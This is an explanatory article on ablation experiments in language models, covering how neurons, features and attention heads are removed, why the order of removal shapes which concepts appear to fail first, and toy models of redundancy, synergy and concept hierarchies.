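# Which concepts language models lose first when neurons and features are removed

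## Neurons, features and what it means to remove a concept

Ablation is a method for studying how a neural network stores what it learned in training. Researchers switch off some of the network's internal parts, run it again and record what has stopped working. With a language model, they can keep switching off parts and note which concepts the model loses early and which it keeps longer.

The concept that fails last may be the one the model stores most robustly. But a concept can also outlast the others because the researcher happened to spare the parts it depends on, or because the test for it was easy.

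### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the sum with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. These dot products are called logits, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

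Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer (MLP). Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) expresses a head's contribution from one earlier position as α · W v, where α is how much attention the head gives that position, v is a short vector computed from the position's contents, and W is a matrix fixed in training. The text a head attends to can be quite different from the token whose logit it raises. In the paper's example, a head attends to the words "Eiffel Tower", but the vector it adds to the residual stream raises the logit of "Yuki", the name that answers the question.

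The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It computes a long list of numbers from the residual stream, and each of these numbers is the activation of one neuron. A neuron's effect is simple: as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, the neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The whole layer therefore adds

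a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ,

where aᵢ changes with the text and wᵢ does not. Some authors use the word more widely. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, count any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, so a "neuron" in older papers may be an entry in an attention head's output.

Each neuron or feature in a layer adds a term to a sum, so a researcher can remove one term without changing the others in that layer. Later layers compute from the altered sum, so their contributions change too.

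### Superposition and features

Early work on real networks found single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes removing a concept harder than it would be if each had its own neuron. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active in many unrelated contexts, including academic citations.

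The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can represent each concept as one of these directions, which is a pattern across many neurons, with only a little interference between concepts. *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* explains that this works well when concepts are rarely active, because two overlapping patterns interfere only when both are active at once.

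The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic researchers showed the effect in a toy network that had to store 400 features with 30 neurons. When all the features were in constant use, the network gave one neuron each to 30 of them and mostly failed the task. Storing features in overlapping sets of neurons became worthwhile only as the features grew rarer. The drawback is that features sharing neurons can be confused. In the post's example, "dog" and "heart" active together might look like "apple".

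Ablating one neuron by setting its output to zero may therefore remove a small part of many concepts without removing any concept entirely. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies an experimental language model whose feed-forward layer computes with fuzzy logic. One unit tracked the difference between function words ("the", "of") and content words, but ablating it changed next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since training had spread the same feature over many units, and warns that ablating single units will understate how much a feature matters.

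Researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find units that match concepts more closely than neurons do. The SAE rewrites a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, plus an error term for the remainder. Each dictionary entry that responds to a recognisable property of the text is a feature. Anthropic's researchers described such features in their Transformer Circuits Thread as "a more monosemantic unit of analysis" than neurons, where monosemantic means having a single meaning.

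Features only partly solve the problem of isolating a concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested autoencoders on concepts such as sentiment, domain and tense, and found that each feature corresponds to at most one concept, but a concept is spread over many features. Removing "past tense" therefore still requires finding all of its features. Amplifying a single feature also tended to affect several concepts, even though the feature corresponded to at most one.

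Researchers now disagree about how far superposition holds for feed-forward neurons. Cammarata argues that the field misread the classic evidence for it, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it only in the residual stream. Even if they are right, facts remain hard to isolate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but also that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

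### How to switch a unit off

Ablating a unit (a neuron, feature, direction or attention head) means replacing its activation with a value that no longer carries its normal signal. If a neuron has activation a(x) on text x, zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over a large body of text, and resampling sets it to a(x′), its value on some other text x′.

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but if a neuron is seldom near zero, later layers rarely received that value in training. Using the average avoids some of this problem, which is why Gema and colleagues prefer mean replacement for attention heads. Resampled values are individually realistic, but they carry information about the wrong text. When the researcher picks x′ so that it calls for a different answer, the method is called counterfactual ablation or activation patching, and the new value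 is misleading as well as uninformative. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that counterfactual ablation did more damage than zeros or averages in the same neurons, so the replacement value alone can change the point at which a concept fails.

Removing features requires an extra step, because the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly and substituting the reconstruction would itself do damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) encodes the activation, sets the chosen features to zero, decodes the result and then adds back the original reconstruction error. On one task that the model had to learn from its prompt, removing nine features this way cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing sets of nine other features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire, left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

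For a direction the operation is a projection. If h is the residual stream and w a direction of length one, *Refit the Probe* (2026) replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · w) w.

The new vector has no component along w, since h′ · w = h · w − h · w = 0, and the components at right angles to w are unchanged.

None of these operations is guaranteed to remove only one concept. *How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they contributed to an abstract pattern, then zeroed them from the top until the pattern had lost half its weight. This also reduced the weight of every other pattern that relied on those neurons. The damaged model still produced answers, but it used a neighbouring pattern to explain the text, so the answers were plausible but of the wrong kind.

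### Three meanings of "concept"

Papers on ablation use the word "concept" for things that call for different tests.

It can mean a fact or relation that the model can state, such as which country Paris belongs to. The test is to ask.

"Concept" can mean a property that a classifier can read from the model's activations. Sajjad and colleagues define a concept similarly, as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "ed" or names of cities. Researchers test for the property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts it from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the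 ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

A concept can also be an ability, such as adding two numbers or copying a name from earlier in the prompt. The test for an ability is performance on new examples, where a memorised answer is of little use.

A model can lose the ability to find an answer in its prompt while keeping its stored facts. Gema and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens with one relevant sentence hidden inside. To answer the question, the model had to use the sentence's meaning, because matching words was not enough. The researchers scored every attention head by how strongly it pushed towards the right answer from the hidden sentence, then ablated the highest-scoring heads first. Ablating five heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401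 to 0.321, and ablating 50 reduced it to 0.000. Ablating random heads left the overlap near its starting level throughout. The damaged model still placed cities in their countries, answered questions about popular subjects and did two-number sums about as well as before.

Probes can also keep detecting a concept when the model's performance falls. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed 130 heads from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and its accuracy at completing abstract patterns fell by 5.5 percentage points. A classifier applied to heads in later layers still identified the pattern every time.

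A failed probe is also weak evidence that a concept has been deleted. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training suppressed a feature so much that linear probes did barely better than chance. A more flexible classifier still detected it, scoring about 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, down from 0.93 before suppression. A ranking that includes a stated fact, a probed property and an ability therefore compares three kinds of test as well as three kinds of content.

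### Removal order and loss order

Experimenters choose the removal order, which is the sequence in which they ablate units, and observe the loss order, which is the sequence in which concepts fail as a result. The loss order depends on the removal order, and there are too many removal orders to test them all. A model with n units has 2ⁿ possible sets to remove and n! orders in which to remove them one by one, and Llama-3.1-70B has 5,120 attention heads, not counting its neurons. Sajjad and colleagues note that finding the group of neurons that jointly carry a concept would mean ablating every combination, which is computationally infeasible, so researchers use rankings and other approximations.

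Pinier and colleagues show how much the ranking matters. Their task presents a sequence such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" and asks for the next word, here "risk". The intact Llama-3.1-70B answered 71.5% of the four-option questions correctly. They then zeroed heads cumulatively in several orders. When they started with the heads that contributed most to the correct answer, accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing after 125 heads, or 2.4% of the total, and reached zero at 800. When they started with heads that attend to the odd one out in a sequence, accuracy was still 63.5% after 800. Removing 800 heads at random typically left it below 50%. The task, model and form of ablation were the same throughout, so the number of heads that can be removed before a concept is lost depends on the removal order as well as the concept.

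This also limits what Gema and colleagues' experiment can show about robustness. Retrieval failed before factual recall, but the researchers had chosen the heads for their role in retrieval. Removing heads ranked by their role in factual recall might well have reversed the order. A fair ranking of which concepts are lost first requires a removal order that favours none of them, and random removal is the obvious candidate.

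Few studies, if any, remove units one by one and report when each of a broad list of concepts fails. Most test one ability, or compare a handful, at several levels of damage. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), a typical example, tested how well models recall a sequence from the prompt as more attention heads are removed. Removing one head made little difference. After 50 of the heads that specialise in copying were removed, one Llama model's probability of moving on to the correct next item was 0.28, compared with 0.90 after 50 random heads were removed.

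An earlier study, *Neural Erosion* (2024), gradually damaged language models and gave them questions from an intelligence test. According to *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), the models lost mathematical reasoning first and linguistic abilities later. These are two very broad categories. In LLaMA 2, the experimenters found the damage easiest to control when they added noise to the first half of the layers, which is not the same as removing units.

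*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) is the closest to a direct study. Wang and Bagci tested eight models on 16 short-answer tasks under seven kinds of damage, one of which silenced a random share of the feed-forward neurons. Within a model, the tasks failed in nearly the same order under all four random kinds of damage, with a median correlation of 0.90. Naming the capitals of well-known countries was the last task to fail, and each extra number in a sum made it fail earlier. Tasks tended to fail later when the intact model preferred the right answer by a wide margin.

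This supports the idea that the order of loss reflects something about the model and not only the damage. But it doesn't yet give a ranking of concepts, because Wang and Bagci ranked whole tasks and looked at individual facts within only two of them. They also removed neurons at random, at a few fixed fractions, and the order did not carry over to long answers such as computer code. The form of the question mattered at least as much as its content, so the same fact can look robust as a multiple-choice question and fragile as a written answer. The share of ability that survived, averaged over all levels of damage, differed by 0.42 between choosing an answer from a list and writing it out twice, compared with 0.33 between the tasks the intact model held most and least securely.

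## What the order of loss could show in theory

Few concepts have units of their own, which makes a loss order harder to interpret. It therefore helps to begin with imaginary models small enough to write down in full.

### The survival count

Let f_c(S) be a model's score on concept c after an experimenter has removed the set of units S, so that the intact model scores f_c(∅). A removal order π lists all n units as π₁, π₂, …, πₙ, and a threshold θ marks the score below which the concept counts as lost. The survival count of c is then

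T_c(π, θ) = the smallest k for which f_c({π₁, …, πₖ}) < θ.

A concept that fails on the third removal has a survival count of 3. This count depends on both π and θ, so "c is more robust than d" is incomplete unless both are specified.

Suppose a model has six units and two concepts. Concept A survives as long as unit 1 or unit 2 remains. Concept B survives as long as at least three of units 3, 4, 5 and 6 remain. Removing any one unit harms neither concept, so a researcher who tested the units one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. If the researcher removes units 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, A fails on the second removal and B on the fourth. If the order is 3, 4, 1, 2, B fails on the second removal and A on the fourth. The two experiments give clear but opposite rankings of which concept is lost first.

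Removing the units in random order seems the fair way to compare A and B. Six units can be removed in 720 orders, but only the positions of A's two units affect the result, which leaves 15 equally likely arrangements. A fails once both of its units are removed, and B fails once two of its four are removed. The table gives the share of orders in which each concept fails on each removal.

| Removal | A fails | B fails |
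|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/15 | 6/15 |
| 3 | 2/15 | 6/15 |
| 4 | 3/15 | 3/15 |
| 5 | 4/15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5/15 | 0 |

The mean survival count is 14/3 for A and 14/5 for B, so A lasts nearly two removals longer on average. (In general, if m of the n units matter and the concept fails when the j-th of them is removed, the mean is j(n + 1)/(m + 1).) But A fails first in 3 of the 15 arrangements, those where both of its units are removed before B has lost two. A researcher who draws a single random order therefore has a one in five chance of getting the ranking backwards.

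The threshold can also reverse the ranking. Suppose B's score is the fraction of units 3 to 6 that remain, while A's score is either 1 or 0. A threshold of 0.75 reproduces the rule above. With a threshold of 0.25, B fails only when all four of its units have been removed, and its mean survival count rises to 28/5. A's stays at 14/3, so B is now more robust on average, and A fails first in two thirds of the removal orders.

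Engineers who study how machines wear out have worked on the same problem. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2012) describes a system's "signature", the list of probabilities that the first, second or k-th failure of a part brings the system down. The columns of the table are the signatures of A and B. *Joint signature of two or more systems with applications to multistate systems* (Marichal, Mathonet and colleagues, 2014) extends the idea to several systems that use the same parts. The joint signature gives the probability that one system fails on removal k and the other on removal l, which is needed to calculate the one-in-five figure. The paper also splits a system with a graded output into several all-or-nothing systems, one for each level of output, which is equivalent to testing a concept at several thresholds.

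Even a complete signature is not enough to determine how a concept is stored. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a system that works as long as units 1 and 2 are intact, or units 2, 3 and 4, or units 3, 4, 5 and 6. A different system works as long as units 1 and 3 are intact, or units 2, 4 and 5, and doesn't depend on unit 6. When units are removed in random order, the two systems have exactly the same chance of failing at each removal. So someone who knew a concept's survival counts perfectly still couldn't tell how many units it depends on.

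These results also assume that removing a part never helps. Removing a unit from a language model sometimes raises a score. A concept might therefore fail on the tenth removal and return on the twelfth, but the survival count records only the first failure.

If every set of units whose removal destroys c also destroys d, then d can never outlast c, whatever order the units are removed in. If some set destroys c but spares d, an experimenter can make c fail first by removing that set first. Either A or B can be made to fail first in this way, since removing units 1 and 2 destroys only A and removing units 3 and 4 destroys only B.

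### Redundancy and synergy as interactions

Single ablations revealed nothing about the six-unit model because all of the damage came from combinations. To separate the effects of combinations from those of single units, define the damage from removing S as D(S) = f_c(∅) − f_c(S). The interaction among a set of units T is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) D(R), summed over all subsets R of T.

For a single unit this is simply the damage from removing it. For a pair it is the damage from removing both, minus the damage from removing each alone:

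I({i, j}) = D({i, j}) − D({i}) − D({j}).

For three units the formula subtracts everything that the singles and pairs already account for, and so on upwards. Adding the terms back together recovers the total:

D(S) = Σ I(T), summed over all non-empty subsets T of S.

This is the Möbius transform, which *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) describes as splitting a function into the separate effect of every subset. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to ablations in transformers. The transform is exact and requires no assumptions about how the model works.

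Redundancy and synergy have opposite signs for a pair of units:

| Arrangement | Damage from removing i | Damage from removing j | Damage from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Additive: each unit supplies half | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Synergistic: the concept needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these arrangements OR, ADDER and AND gates. In the language models studied, OR gates typically linked backup routes for one function, while AND gates often joined different functions that were all necessary. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measures synergy between attention heads and compares it to depth perception, which neither eye can supply alone.

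Many papers calculate interactions from the units that are present instead of the damage from removing them, which reverses the sign for a pair. Marichal and Mathonet, for example, write a redundant pair as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if the unit works and 0 if it doesn't, so the redundancy appears as −1. For larger groups, the sign alone doesn't reliably show whether units are redundant or needed together. When interactions are calculated from damage, three units that a concept needs together have pair interactions of −1 but a three-way interaction of +1.

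In the six-unit model, concept A has one interaction, +1 for units 1 and 2. Concept B has +1 for each of its six pairs, −2 for each of its four triples and +3 for all four units together. The triples are negative because the pairs overcount. Removing units 3, 4 and 5 removes three pairs that are each enough to destroy B, but B can fail only once, so the triple's −2 reduces the total from 3 to 1.

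B also shows that whether two units are redundant depends on which others the experimenter has already removed. While units 5 and 6 are intact, units 3 and 4 are redundant, since removing either one does no harm. Once unit 5 is removed, B needs all three of the others, so units 3 and 4 become synergistic.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that a single signed score for a pair can miss this kind of structure entirely. Their example has three binary inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Knowing only two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output, so all the information lies in the triple. Some standard scores are zero for every pair, while others are plus or minus a quarter, which wrongly suggests weak pairwise effects. They recommend recording the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy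 that a pair shows across all states of the other units.

An experiment's starting point determines which arrangements it can find. Removing unit 1 from the intact six-unit model does not affect A, but restoring unit 1 to a model that has lost all its units brings A back. With a synergistic pair, removing one unit destroys the concept, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that removal from an intact model can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, while restoration to a damaged model can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates.

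Loss-order experiments start from the intact model, so they detect redundancy only after the damage has exhausted the spare copies. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single units in the intact model can't detect it any better, because a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a unit that plays no part in the task.

To find such backups, one can remove a set S of units and then measure how much further damage removing unit u does. The difference between this damage and the damage from removing u from the intact model equals the sum of all interactions, of every order, between u and members of S. In the six-unit model, removing unit 4 does no damage at first but destroys B once unit 3 is gone, and the difference of 1 is the interaction between them. Experiments on backup heads in GPT-2 use this comparison because listing the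 interactions one by one is impractical in a real model. Six units have 63 possible terms, while the attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B form about 13 million pairs, before counting triples.

### Averaging over removal orders

A common response to order dependence is to average it away. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, does this for single units. For every possible removal order, record how much extra damage occurs at the moment unit i goes, then take the mean:

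φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [D(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − D(Pᵢ)], summed over all orders,

where Pᵢ is the set of units that went before i. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) estimates such values by removing many combinations of a network's units, and *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) applies the same idea to attention heads and grammar.

In the six-unit model, units 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 1/2 for concept A, and units 3 to 6 each have 1/4 for concept B. When a concept is all-or-nothing, a unit's Shapley value is the probability that its removal is the one that destroys the concept when units are removed in random order. The signature, by contrast, describes when the concept fails.

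The Shapley value treats all orders equally, but it does not distinguish redundancy from synergy. Concept A needs unit 1 or unit 2, while a concept A* needs both. In each case the two units matter equally and no others matter, so each of the two has a Shapley value of 1/2. But A* fails as soon as either unit is removed, so its mean survival count is 7/3, half that of A.

The interactions explain why. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members, so

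φᵢ = Σ I(T)/|T|, summed over all sets T that contain i.

For A, this gives 1/2, which is half of the +1 interaction between the units. For A*, it also gives 1/2, which is the unit's own effect of 1 minus half for the negative interaction.

Survival counts give interactions different weights. *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (2011) shows how to write a signature in terms of the Möbius transform. It follows that an all-or-nothing concept has a mean survival count, over random orders, of

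(n + 1) Σ I(T) · |T|/(|T| + 1).

The mean survival count is 7 × 2/3 = 14/3 for A and 7 × (1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3) = 7/3 for A*. It therefore differs between the two, while the Shapley value is the same for both, but we can't tell from it that A fails before B in one order out of five.

The averages can hide a wide range in real models. Aghilar and colleagues took ten attention heads in GPT-2 that help the model decide which of two people in a sentence receives something, and tested all 1,024 combinations of them. One head added between 0.32 and about 1.8 logits to the correct name's lead over the wrong one, depending on the state of the other nine. Another head's contribution ranged from about −0.25 to 0.78 logits, so it hurt the answer in some combinations and helped in others.

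One remedy is to keep some of the interactions. In several examples in *Learning to Understand*, Kang (2024) found that a small number of Möbius terms could reproduce the original function up to twice as faithfully as the same number of Shapley values.

Shapley values have a further problem in language models that they don't have in the six-unit model. A Shapley value gives equal weight to every stage of removal, so about half of its weight falls on states in which more than half of the units are gone. By then, a real model can usually no longer produce sentences, and damage to a concept is not very informative about that concept. Averaging over complete orders mixes this damage with the more informative effects of early removals.

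### When specific concepts depend on general ones

If a model loses "dog" before "animal", its specific concept seems to depend on its general one. Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of meanings, show a similar pattern, which makes this interpretation more appealing.

In a simple model of this idea, g units carry "animal", and "dog" and "cat" each have d further units of their own. The units within each group are redundant, so "animal" survives while at least one of the g shared units remains. "Dog" survives while at least one shared unit and at least one dog unit remain, and the same rule applies to "cat".

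If T_shared is the removal that takes the last shared unit and T_own is the removal that takes the last dog unit, then

T_animal = T_shared and T_dog = min(T_shared, T_own).

Whatever the removal order, the model therefore can never keep "dog" after losing "animal". This is the special case in which every set of neurons and features whose removal destroys "animal" also destroys "dog".

If all the dog units are removed before the shared units, the model loses "dog" and keeps "animal" and "cat". If all the shared units are removed first, the model loses all three concepts at the same step, even though the units exclusive to dogs and cats may be untouched.

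Under random removal, "dog" fails strictly before "animal" when the last survivor among the g shared units and d dog units is a shared one. The probability of that is g/(g + d). The probability that all three concepts fail together is

1 − 2g/(g + d) + g/(g + 2d).

| Shared units (g) | Units per specific concept (d) | "Dog" fails before "animal" | All three fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
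| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 8/15 |

Dependence alone rules out losing the general concept before the specific one, but it doesn't make the specific one fail first. For "dog" to fail clearly first, "animal" must also have more copies. If "animal" has few, everything will most likely be lost at once. *The joint survival signature of coherent systems with shared components* (2020) gives the general mathematics for two systems that share some parts.

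Measurements of activations offer some support for this model. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared the vectors for general concepts, such as "mammal", with those for specific ones, such as "dog". The cosine between them averaged 0.72, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The part that distinguished the specific concept was almost exactly perpendicular to the general concept's vector. If "dog" is "mammal" plus a perpendicular part, a cosine of 0.72 means the shared part makes up about half of the squared length of the "dog" vector (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

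But this geometry shows only that the concepts share something, not that "dog" needs the shared part. Because the difference between "dog" and "cat" is at right angles to "mammal", a projection that removes the "mammal" direction leaves that difference intact, and later layers could go on using it. Later layers might instead need both parts to produce anything about dogs, as in the model with exclusive units, and the angles would be the same.

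### The rival explanation: similarity

A model can also lose specific concepts before general ones if it has no store for "animal". Suppose each item is a pattern spread over many units, and the patterns for "dog" and "cat" are close together while the pattern for "car" is far away. Any damage that weakens the patterns will make "dog" and "cat" hard to tell apart before it makes either hard to tell from "car".

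Suppose the distance between "dog" and "cat" is 1 and the distance between "dog" and "car" is 3, and that damage multiplies every distance by γ while random noise keeps a fixed size σ. If the model chooses the nearer pattern, the chance that it confuses two items a distance Δ apart is Φ(−γΔ/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, the intact model confuses "dog" with "cat" about 2% of the time and almost never confuses "dog" with "car". At γ = ½, the rates are 16% and 0.1%. At γ = ¼, they are 31% and 7%. Removing a random three quarters of the units gives roughly γ = ½, because the squared distance is a sum over units.

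A damaged model will often mistake a dog for a cat, but it can still correctly answer that the dog is an animal, because cats are animals too. Every correct identification gives the correct category, and so do many of the mistakes. The concept "animal" therefore outlasts "dog" even with no units of its own.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) provide a more general basis for this argument in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied simple linear networks that learn which properties belong to which items. A number called a singular value measures the strength of each distinction in the data, and in hierarchical data, broad distinctions have larger singular values than fine ones. A distinction of strength s takes time roughly proportional to 1/s to learn, so the network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish.

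Their theory is about learning, but its singular values also matter for damage. In a simplified version of their example, a canary and a salmon can move, an oak and a rose have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or swimming. The singular value is √3, or about 1.73, for the distinction between animals and plants, and 1 for the distinction between canary and salmon. If damage multiplies both values by γ, and noise hides any distinction weaker than 0.5, the network can no longer tell the canary from the salmon once half of the signal is gone, but it can tell animals from plants until about 71% is gone. Between those two points, it treats the canary and the salmon as an average animal that half flies and half swims.

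Ordinary text may be enough to produce such patterns in language models. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words tend to appear together more often when they are close in WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They proved that if this association falls steadily with distance in an idealised tree, the main axes of variation among the word vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. They found this pattern in word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, and in the fixed vectors that Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, uses to compute its logits.

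Nava and Wyart's result also weakens the geometric evidence for a separate "animal" store. Park and colleagues had earlier found that the difference between a specific concept and its parent is nearly at right angles to the parent, and had explained this by what a useful representation should do. Nava and Wyart's co-occurrence model reproduces those near-right angles without assuming this. Training on text could therefore give a model a hierarchy of directions whether or not later layers use the general concept to represent the specific one.

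The similarity explanation also has a weakness, because it may predict only a small gap between the loss of fine distinctions and the loss of broad ones. The curve that Nava and Wyart fitted for organisms, 1.967 · e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart, implies that the squared distance from "bird" to "fish" is only about 8% smaller than from "bird" to "tree". If patterns inside the model are no more unequal than that, damage should make the model confuse a bird with a fish only slightly sooner than with a tree. A large gap would need some other cause, such as patterns that become more similar in the middle layers or a test on which category answers are easy to guess.

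### Telling the explanations apart

Watching "dog" fail before "animal" under random removal can't decide between the explanations, since both predict it. Removing the right units deliberately could.

Suppose a researcher removes only the units that respond in the same way to dogs, cats and other animals but not to cars. If "dog" depends on a store for "animal", the model should lose the ability to name or describe dogs and cats, even though the units specific to each are intact. If similarity is the whole explanation, the model should still be able to tell dogs from cats but become worse at telling dogs from cars, so the broad distinction would suffer first. This is because the patterns can be written as m + u for "dog" and m + v for "cat", where m is what they have in common, and the difference between them, u − v, doesn't contain m.

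This experiment has to measure the model's own answers, because a probe could still detect the unused dog units and make a real dependence look like mere similarity.

The distances between patterns can't replace the experiment, because distance is the same in both directions and dependence may not be. For example, "dog" may depend on "animal" without "animal" depending on "dog". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) makes the same objection to cosine similarity. It found that accuracy at recognising the relation between a specific word and a general one fell by 0.24 to 0.29 when the researchers reversed the pair. Models therefore encode something about the direction of the relation, but a model could encode that a dog is an animal without depending on "animal" to produce "dog".

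Saxe and colleagues show that a middle-level category such as "bird" can have a larger singular value than "animal" when birds differ strongly enough from other animals. In that case, if the order of loss depends on similarity, "bird" may outlast "animal", an exception to the usual order. If "bird" strictly depends on "animal", this cannot happen in any removal order, so a few clear cases would be strong evidence against strict dependence.

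Random removal can still help if the researcher records which concepts fail together in each of many removal orders, instead of averaging the results. If "dog" and "cat" share a store, they should fail on the same removal more often than two items from different categories whose patterns are equally close. These joint failures are evidence of a shared store only if "car" survives the same removals, because in a general collapse all the concepts fail together whether or not they share units.

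## How the order is measured and how the choices change it

In a real model, the experimenter has to choose the concepts, scores and removal orders, which were given in the six-unit model. Each choice can change which concept seems to fail first.

### The procedure

A full experiment has roughly these steps:

1. Choose the concepts and a readout for each, and score them all in the intact model.
2. Choose the kind of unit to remove and the value that will replace its activation.
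3. Rank the units, using different texts from those in the test.
4. Remove units from the top of the ranking in steps, so that each set contains the previous one.
5. After each step, score every concept on the same questions, along with a general measure of language ability.
6. Set a threshold for each concept and record its survival count.
7. Repeat with other rankings, with the first ranking reversed, and with several random orders that remove the same number of units at each step.

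A survival count is only as precise as the steps between tests. Pinier and colleagues tested their models after removing 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 32, 50, 80 and 125 heads, and so on in widening steps. Llama-3.1-70B first fell below the guessing level at 125 heads, so the true count could be anything from 81 to 125, and two concepts that failed within that gap would tie. Wide steps can also miss a decline. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed attention heads from small models and found that their accuracy on maths problems held up and then fell sharply. In the two smallest models, the first sweep missed the fall, and Mishra then had to remove heads one at a time.

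Changing the threshold reversed the ranking of concepts in the six-unit model, but the threshold may matter less for broad tasks under random damage. Wang and Bagci used no threshold. They modelled the share of its ability on a task that a language model keeps after damage as e^(−nh), where h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the task's fragility. If this held exactly, a task would reach any threshold θ at h = −ln θ / n, so changing θ would change the survival counts but not their order. The formula explained 87% to 95% of the variance when they silenced random neurons, zeroed random weights or added noise.

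Researchers need the random orders in step 7 to distinguish the loss of a concept from the effect of removing the same number of units of any kind. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) replaced the 1% of units most closely tied to grammar with their average values, and grammar scores fell by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered them by 5.82%, so about three quarters of the drop did not depend on which units the researchers picked. The choice mattered far more in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Zeroing five heads selected for maths cut Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by about 41%, compared with 6% for five random heads.

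A random control gives survival counts only if it is a complete removal order. Pinier and colleagues drew five random orders and removed the heads in each from first to last. Drawing a new random set at each size would show the average damage at that size, but a concept could fail when one set is removed and survive the removal of a larger, different set.

### Ranking once or after every removal

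The cheapest way to rank units is to score each one in the intact model and keep that order throughout. A greedy ranking scores all the units, removes the top one, scores the rest again in the damaged model, and repeats. For n units, ranking once takes n scores, while a complete greedy ranking takes

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2.

Scoring each of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads once takes 5,120 scores, while removing them all greedily takes about 13.1 million. Each score requires running the model on a whole set of texts. Stopping after k removals reduces the greedy total for n heads to roughly kn scores.

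The extra computation in a greedy ranking reveals redundancy. In the six-unit model, every unit scores zero when the experimenter ablates it alone, so ranking once gives a six-way tie. A greedy ranking also starts with a tie, but if it removes unit 1 first, unit 2 then scores 1, and concept A fails on the second removal. If it starts with unit 3, concept B fails on the second removal instead. However, a greedy ranking tests only one further removal at a time. If any one of three units were enough to keep a concept, none of them would score above zero until the other two were gone, and the ranking would pick those two only by luck.

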